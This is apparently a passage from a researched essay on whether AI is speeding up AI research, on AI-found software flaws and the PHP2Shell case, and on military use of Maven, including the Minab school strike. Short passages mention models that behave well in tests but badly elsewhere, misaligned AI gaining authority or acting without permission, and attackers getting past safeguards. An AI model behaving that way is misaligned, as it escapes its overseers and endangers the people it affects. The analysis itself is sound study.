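Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

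An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful. If a task takes a person three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, a 23% success rate saves an average of 21 minutes per task, and a 46% rate saves 63 minutes. Doubling the success rate triples the time saved, provided the researcher can spot failures quickly.

People still provide most of the direction. OpenAI wrote in September that staff set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. When agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of those successes needed at least one human intervention. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they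 discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

Anthropic has also delegated a lot of its AI research and development to its Claude models. By its own measure, they led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure deserves some caution because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

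Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Research has not necessarily sped up as much. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis, one reader supposed that half of the engineers' time went to other work that could not be sped up. In that case, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise suggests either that the other work also sped up or that engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before.

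### Whether models are improving faster

Making researchers more productive brings superhuman AI closer only if the models improve faster as a result. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether model progress had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

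METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured this on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in a single year (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

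Most of the benchmarks have clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

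A good alternative explanation is that Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models, while Anthropic's doubled in speed only in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were poor at the time. If they had caused Anthropic's, one might expect them to have sped up OpenAI again too, but each company shows a single doubling. METR accepts that something other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and bases its 80% figure on the more recent period. With so much of the evidence redacted, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is better.

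Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

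The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), however, reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He seems to have used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Such help can be important without changing the trend, for example if further gains are also becoming harder to find. The October report is better evidence because it at least includes measurements.

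### OpenAI's sudden fall in loss

In November OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on a sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

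The dates don't fit self-improvement very well as an explanation for this acceleration. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and it was June before they ran for more hours than people worked. Researchers would have done most of the work on the February and March models even earlier. Agents are therefore very unlikely to have started the acceleration, though they may have helped to sustain it.

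A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI's president described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it could make quick gains once it solved the problem. The loss figures fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurements, including the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI splits text into pieces. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, loss should fall more slowly once it has caught up.

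Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note, explains that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend over the past few months while two broad capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn a longer answer into a better one, which a test of single predictions cannot measure. Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score on its capability index had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

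The evidence supports a modest speed-up at one company, probably caused in large part by AI, and a jump at another that has a more ordinary explanation. None of it shows runaway acceleration. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

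### Judgement on open-ended problems

The papers that expert reviewers rejected came from CRUX, a series of tests in which Kapoor and colleagues give AI agents long, messy assignments. The researchers designed it because most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. They considered the rejection unambiguous and plan to repeat the test with better models and better supporting software.

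This is good evidence that agents can't yet run a research project from start to finish, and it is consistent with what OpenAI's researchers said about judgement. It is weaker evidence about whether agents can improve AI models. Researchers have to persuade an expert that a paper's question was worth asking, but a change to a training method only has to work, and a company can often check that by training a small model and measuring its loss. Much AI research is therefore easier to check than a scientific paper. Someone still has to decide which of many possible changes deserve an expensive test at full scale, and agents lack that kind of judgement.

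Alignment research is harder to check than capability research, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly elsewhere. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will help with alignment too, but wrote in September that it cannot assume safety progress will keep pace.

Checking results takes time even in mathematics, where answers are definite. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. As agents produce more ideas, companies will have to spend more of their effort on sorting them.

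### Chips, memory and electricity

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An AI researcher must usually train a model to test an idea, so a hundred researchers testing a hundred ideas need a hundred times the chips. AI researchers also run on chips, so each extra agent leaves slightly fewer for experiments. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so faster coding was not the only reason.

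More computing power is hard to get quickly. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency says grid connection delays are holding back growth, as are shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips into a working unit). Memory is so scarce that phone prices are rising. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and advance orders for AI take up about half of the available capacity.

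These shortages constrain AI companies, and a clever model can't overcome them just by thinking. It could help design a better chip, but people would still have to build the factory and wait for electrical transformers. The shortages constrain research less than they constrain the industry as a whole, though, because a company that runs short of chips can move some from serving customers to running experiments, at the cost of revenue. It can also find algorithms that get more from the chips it has. A shortage would then slow the public's use of AI before it slowed research.

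### Whether more researchers can replace computing power

If AI companies soon have ten times as much research labour but hardly any more chips, how much faster they progress will depend on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

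When they counted a company's research computing power as a simple total, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means that extra researchers can readily make up for missing chips. But when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, assuming that the most useful experiments are close to full size, the elasticity was slightly below zero. A negative value is impossible in theory, so in practice this means zero. Labour and computing power would then combine in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies.

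The table shows what happens under these estimates and two values between them if computing power stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight in the weak-link formula.

| Elasticity | Speed of research with ten times the labour | Highest possible speed, however much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (simple total) | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
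| 0 (full-size experiments) | No change | No change |

If the step from near-human to superhuman AI would take five years at the present pace, ten times the labour would cut it to about 13 months with the highest elasticity and leave it at five years with the lowest. Both figures leave out the likelihood that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The data are also very limited, covering four companies over ten years, and the answer depends on one assumption about which experiments count.

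Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that computing power will not hold research back much until late in the process. Plentiful, able researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson also notes that algorithms kept improving even as leading models grew so fast that companies could run fewer experiments near full size. Companies could also favour the ways of making AI more capable that need the fewest chips.

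The historical point is the strongest of these because it bears directly on the assumption behind the lower estimate. The argument about smaller experiments is weaker because some methods work well in a small model but fail in a large one, and researchers discover this only by paying to train the large one.

METR's assessment offers a little new evidence. If labour and computing power combined in fixed proportions, and chips were already the scarce input, AI assistance could not have sped up Anthropic's progress without faster growth in computing power. METR thinks that it did. So either the elasticity of substitution is above zero, or Anthropic had been short of labour and chips have yet to become the scarce input. In the second case, the speed-up would stop once chips ran short, so extrapolating from the past year could overstate future progress.

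### External limits on self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because the most valuable knowledge comes from outside the company. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took over two decades because engineers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could safely collect more data. Drug testing and economic policy need experiments on people, and societies limit how fast researchers may run them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, as it has for years, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

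The AI Futures Project replies that these speed limits depend on how much data an AI needs to learn something. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect a weakness of past systems that better ones might not share. An AI that learned efficiently enough could extract a lot of social knowledge from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. The researchers accept that progress will be gradual, but they compare it to the slope of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps and is still too steep to ski down.

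The 2026 reports are not enough to settle this, because both camps expected AI to take on research work gradually. They disagree about how much the pace will increase, and a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one is compatible with either view. Results in particular fields are more informative. AI has outdone the best mathematicians on some problems without any experiments on people or institutions, so in some fields outside limits don't prevent superhuman ability. In open-ended research, where feedback is slow and vague, agents still fall short, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

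The comparison with teenagers is less persuasive than it looks because a new driver has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Still, people show that far more efficient learning is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why machines could never match it. Their argument is strongest against the possibility of a single AI that excels at nearly all cognitive work, including medicine and government. It is much weaker against the possibility of AI that is superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research, which might be able to learn other kinds of work faster.

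AI companies may also reach superintelligence without a leap in ability. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press report on the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, describes an AI that never gets cleverer than a person but runs in more and more copies. If a company starts with 1,000 copies and the number grows tenfold every year, it has 100 million after five years. The researchers would count these copies collectively as superintelligent because they share what they learn and think much faster than people. But this route depends heavily on the supply of chips. If the number only tripled every year, the company would have 243,000 copies after five years.

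### How slow customers could delay superhuman AI

One clear way slow adoption elsewhere could delay superhuman AI is by limiting the money AI companies have. Customers' payments help buy the chips, and investors are more willing to fund the rest when sales are growing. So far, the slow spread of AI through ordinary workplaces has not kept sales down, and a fairly small number of heavy users can evidently pay for a lot of research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

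A made-up example shows how much a slowdown in sales might matter. Suppose superhuman AI needs 100 times today's computing power, and computing power grows as fast as revenue. If revenue grows eightfold a year, superhuman AI arrives in 2.2 years. If slower customers cut that growth to 3.2-fold, it arrives in 4.0 years, about 21 months later. But if research also makes algorithms three times as efficient every year, it arrives in 1.4 or 2.0 years, and the delay shrinks to seven months. Faster research inside the companies therefore shortens the delay that slow customers cause. In practice, shortages would keep computing power from growing eightfold a year for long, and might then matter more than slow customers.

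Outside institutions can also slow AI companies directly, by refusing to connect a data centre to the grid or by regulating training. Some people in the industry want limits on training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to train models past certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, or use the waiting time to develop better training methods. A limit like this would be a deliberate decision to slow research, not a result of slow adoption by hospitals and factories.

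Those habits will probably delay the ordinary use of superhuman AI by years. They will delay its arrival much less, unless labour is a poor substitute for computing power and revenue from customers runs short at the same time.

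## Finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

Attackers and defenders can use similar AI models to look for flaws in the same software. A defender who finds one then needs other people to repair the program and install the new version, while an attacker can exploit it immediately. If slow institutions held back harm as much as they hold back benefits, both sides would be delayed about equally. AI found so many flaws in 2026 that the two delays can now be compared.

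### Who controls each stage

A security flaw is a weakness in a program that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read private data or take over a server. The program's *maintainers*, the developers who look after it, can fix the flaw, but users stay exposed until they install the fixed version.

| Stage | Who controls it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Anyone who can examine the software | Skill, computing power and access to the best AI models |
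| Reporting it | The finder | Checking that the flaw is real |
| Fixing it | The maintainers | Too few people, testing, disagreement over side effects |
| Installing the fix | Everyone who runs the software | Neglect, fear of breaking something, old versions that get no fix |
| Attacking | The attacker | Making the attack work reliably and finding worthwhile targets |

A defender has to complete the first four stages, while an attacker needs only the first and the last. An attacker can sometimes skip the first as well, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. People who find a flaw therefore often keep it secret until the maintainers are ready to release a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a five-stage version for flaws found by AI, in which maintainers decide who learns of them first.

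Repairs can be fast when one organisation controls several stages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft writes, tests and distributes its own updates, so it doesn't have to persuade outside volunteers to accept its fixes, though its customers can still put off installing them.

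### Twice as many flaws, and the same share exploited

By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. On one academic test, AI models found under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

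The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so finding a flaw is evidently not enough for an attack. Many flaws are hard to use or give an attacker little of value, and attackers have limited time and skill.

But if the share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. In round numbers, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers could have exploited only 700 flaws a year, the share would have fallen to 0.7%. Either their capacity grew about as fast as the number of flaws, or they had capacity to spare and used whichever flaws were worth using. Both explanations suggest that attackers' bottlenecks limited harm less than the steady percentage implies.

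The percentage is also a crude measure of harm. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn. It counts a flaw with one victim the same as a flaw with a million.

Flaws that defenders find first may be less likely than average to be exploited. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 recorded flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Attackers had exploited two of them, compared with about six expected at the usual rate. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that early discovery sometimes lets maintainers act before attackers do.

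### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could. It gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model, and it also reports some flaws to open-source maintainers itself. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone can read and reuse.)

The model finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them. On November 2 Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck, so verification is a weak link here too.

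Fixes are even rarer. Poireault notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck concludes that Glasswing overwhelms maintainers with findings of little value, citing 1,654 duplicates and Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws.

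*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared this criticism with Anthropic's own figures and accepted only part of it. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is also misleading, because maintainers had not yet heard about most of the candidates. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

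Even that figure is probably too low, because the ledger is slow to record repairs. Anthropic published it in May and did not update it until about the start of September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of the increase from 217 presumably reflects late record-keeping. Still, most of the flaws lack a confirmed fix, and a stronger model would add to the backlog unless it also helped people fix flaws faster.

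### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a server. The episode involved every stage in the table, and the longest delay came before AI contributed anything.

In 2024, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a security flaw while repairing something else. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, and each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure". The team has since begun deciding by majority.

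The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers through a flaw in PHP. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

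**August 11 to October 20: repair and leak.** The foundation's security staff made a fix their top priority and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The maintainers also shared fixes in advance with large hosting companies. On October 17 somebody tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon as saying it did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. On October 20 the flaws' reference numbers spread online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation brought the release forward by a day.

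Early on the morning of October 21, the software supplier Chainguard published copies of PHP that already contained the emergency fix. Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) that the foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. PHP released the fix at 13:40 UTC, 71 days after Calif's report. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, many as a precaution.

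**Attacks, October 21 to 28**

By October 26, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 internet addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, but no widespread exploitation. News of real victims came two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers had apparently used AI to help write their software.

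On October 23, two days after the emergency fix, another serious PHP flaw became public. Users waited almost four weeks for a repair (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). On November 19 the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

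The damage was much smaller than many people had feared. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of known victims, because the reaction itself probably protected many sites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both coordinated disclosure, which largely held until the release, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

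OpenAI said that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, as Constantin reports in *PHP2Shell* (2026). The known dates support this, since the first recorded attempt to exploit them came more than two months after Calif's report. But the fix took so long that attackers started four days before its release.

### The head start over open models

Defenders can get a head start because AI companies control who uses their most capable models. A developer loses that control when it releases an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates how long the best of these models take to match closed ones in cybersecurity.

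If that estimate is right, a defender with early access to a new closed model has about 6.5 months to find and fix flaws before anyone can look for them with an equally capable open model. The PHP maintainers' fix would have taken 71 days of that time, leaving about four months for everyone else to install it.

AI companies are trying to put more defenders in this position. Anthropic has merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access, as Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. But some attackers use closed models too. The group that took over the 25 servers had installed Anthropic's Claude Code, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Anthropic can block a customer it catches hacking, but the head start does not protect anyone from an attacker who gets past its checks or steals the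 model.

A larger gap in ability could make defenders' head start more or less useful, depending on how fast they repair the flaws the better model finds. Suppose open models stay 6.5 months behind closed ones, and defenders start repairing flaws as soon as a new closed model finds them. Suppose also that when an open model reaches the same ability 6.5 months later, it finds every flaw that remains.

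| Flaws the model finds | Flaws repaired per month | Repaired when open models catch up | Left for attackers to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 650 | 350 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 650 | 4,350 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 3,250 | 1,750 |
| 5,000 | 715 | about 4,650 | about 350 |

If a model finds five times as many flaws and repairs get no faster, attackers are left with more than twelve times as many unrepaired flaws. Even if repairs also become five times as fast, five times as many flaws remain unrepaired. Repairs would have to become about seven times as fast to keep the number of unrepaired flaws the same.

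A good counterargument is that defenders can run the open models too, and first repair the flaws those models can find. The harder flaws can wait, because most attackers cannot yet find them. A wider gap lets defenders see more of the flaws that attackers will later be able to find, and they can also use the strongest models to write repairs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote a repair for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. People would still have to review and install the repairs, but few human experts could do the rest so cheaply.

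How many months open models lag behind closed ones also matters more than how much less capable they are. If open models fell a year behind, defenders would have that year to make repairs. If the lag stayed at six or seven months while all models improved faster, defenders would have no more time than before, and attackers would gain more ability with each new open model. A wider ability gap would also make the theft of a closed model more damaging. A wider gap therefore helps defenders mainly if the lag also lengthens, or if repair speeds up more than discovery does.

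### Which delays more capability would shorten

PHP's maintainers were slow partly because they had too few people, and AI could help with that. Since July, the PHP security team, which is separate from the foundation, has handled more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI already helps sort incoming reports, but *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a person reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. A much more reliable model could take over some of that work if the team trusted it.

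The security team had argued for months about a flaw that might have been harmless, and it chose a fix only after AI-assisted researchers showed that the flaw was dangerous. In this case greater capability reduced an institutional delay, though the repair still took ten weeks.

Installation is less likely to speed up. Before the release, an analysis of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP found at least 758,000 with versions too old to receive fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. But the hosting company DreamHost had applied the fix across its whole network by the next day. Central control makes a large difference, as at Microsoft. A superhuman model could write a perfect fix for an abandoned server, but somebody with access would still have to install it.

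Attackers also face delays. The group that took over 25 servers narrowed about 19,000 possible targets to 240, so it succeeded against about a tenth of those it selected. One computer scientist explained that the attack worked well on a quiet test machine but much less reliably on a busy website. After breaking in, a criminal still has to make money and avoid arrest, and a spy has to find something worth stealing.

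Making an attack reliable, however, is a technical problem that better AI could help solve. By October 26 the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased version of the attack that, according to its chief executive, worked on servers with normal settings and under heavy load. The company had been auditing PHP, not attacking anyone, but its work showed that experts could make the attack reliable. Most attackers lacked that expertise, and a sufficiently capable model could supply it. Attackers also did not need to wait for a committee to agree or a customer to schedule maintenance.

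So institutions slow defenders more than attackers. Defenders have to wait whenever other people must agree or act, while attackers are held back mostly by a lack of skill, time and good targets. More capable AI helps both sides with skill and time, but defenders still have to wait for other people. Attackers can also choose the weakest system, since breaking into one may be enough. This applies to human attackers, and would apply to an AI acting on its own if it had internet access.

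The evidence on finding flaws gives some support to the claim that superhuman AI is no riskier than near-human AI. Current models already find more flaws than people can check or attackers use, so a superhuman model that only found more might add little risk at first. The extra risk would come from turning many more of those flaws into reliable attacks on many systems at once. Near-human AI can help a skilled group do this to 25 servers, while superhuman AI might let an unskilled person do it to thousands, including old servers that nobody maintains.

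In the longer run, superhuman AI could favour defenders, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each needs fixing only once. AI could also rewrite old software to make whole classes of mistake impossible. But people would have to adopt the safer software, and organisations that have run the same version of PHP for ten years are likely to be among the last.

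## Military targeting and AI that institutions choose to trust

A misaligned AI, one with aims nobody intended, could gain influence when institutions adopt it and give it authority, or it could act without permission. Slow adoption directly delays the first route, because an AI has no authority over budgets, prisoners or missiles until somebody grants it. Armed forces are a good test of how long institutions resist adopting AI, because their mistakes kill people and their lawyers and senior officers have to review decisions.

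### From trial to mass use

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video. By that December, US forces were using its software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, as Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, and it can suggest targets and weapons.

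Maven contributed to civilian deaths long before its use became widespread. During a US raid in Syria in 2019, its software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack that killed two farm labourers and blew off a third man's arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after Maven arrived. But the number of strikes it assisted is classified, so the rise may have had other causes.

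Maven's use expanded greatly with the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. *Palantir's War* (2026) describes the formal commitment that followed. In a letter of March 20, the deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that secures its long-term use, by the end of September.

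Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that slow diffusion would remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, mainly for safety reasons. They had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Maven partly fits the prediction, since more than eight years passed between its first use in the field and its use on this scale. But the slow integration was a poor guide to what followed. Better software must have helped, because the early versions could not plan a strike. But the software was presumably much the same on the day before the war as on the war's first day, and the number of targets rose because commanders were now fighting a war.

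The military also seems to have accepted lower accuracy in exchange for speed. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may be better, but an institution that needs speed may not insist on the superhuman reliability that people want from driverless cars.

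One case does not refute a prediction about what usually happens. Regulators and courts can block a new tool in medicine and criminal justice, while an army at war mostly oversees itself and fears that its enemy will move faster. The AI Futures Project had named the military among the adopters that matter most, but it was still surprised by how early the Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. The *AI 2027* scenario had placed such contracts in late 2026.

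### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on March 7 without providing evidence. US officials have since confirmed to several news organisations that US forces were involved.

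The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Most accounts agree that US intelligence about the site was out of date, but they differ on how the error led to a strike.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human analysts for the strike. In their account, the base was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. People would have checked the list again in the last day or two before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have turned up the school, so AI might have caught the mistake. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely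 cause.

Other reports give the software a larger role. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven took the wrong classification from a US database and passed it on unchecked. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if it did, retired general David Petraeus could be right that a human made the final call.

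CNN's sources put more blame on commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the military's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Harici, which also retold the CNN report, adds that a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If this is accurate, the safeguards were in place and the people responsible for them overrode them.

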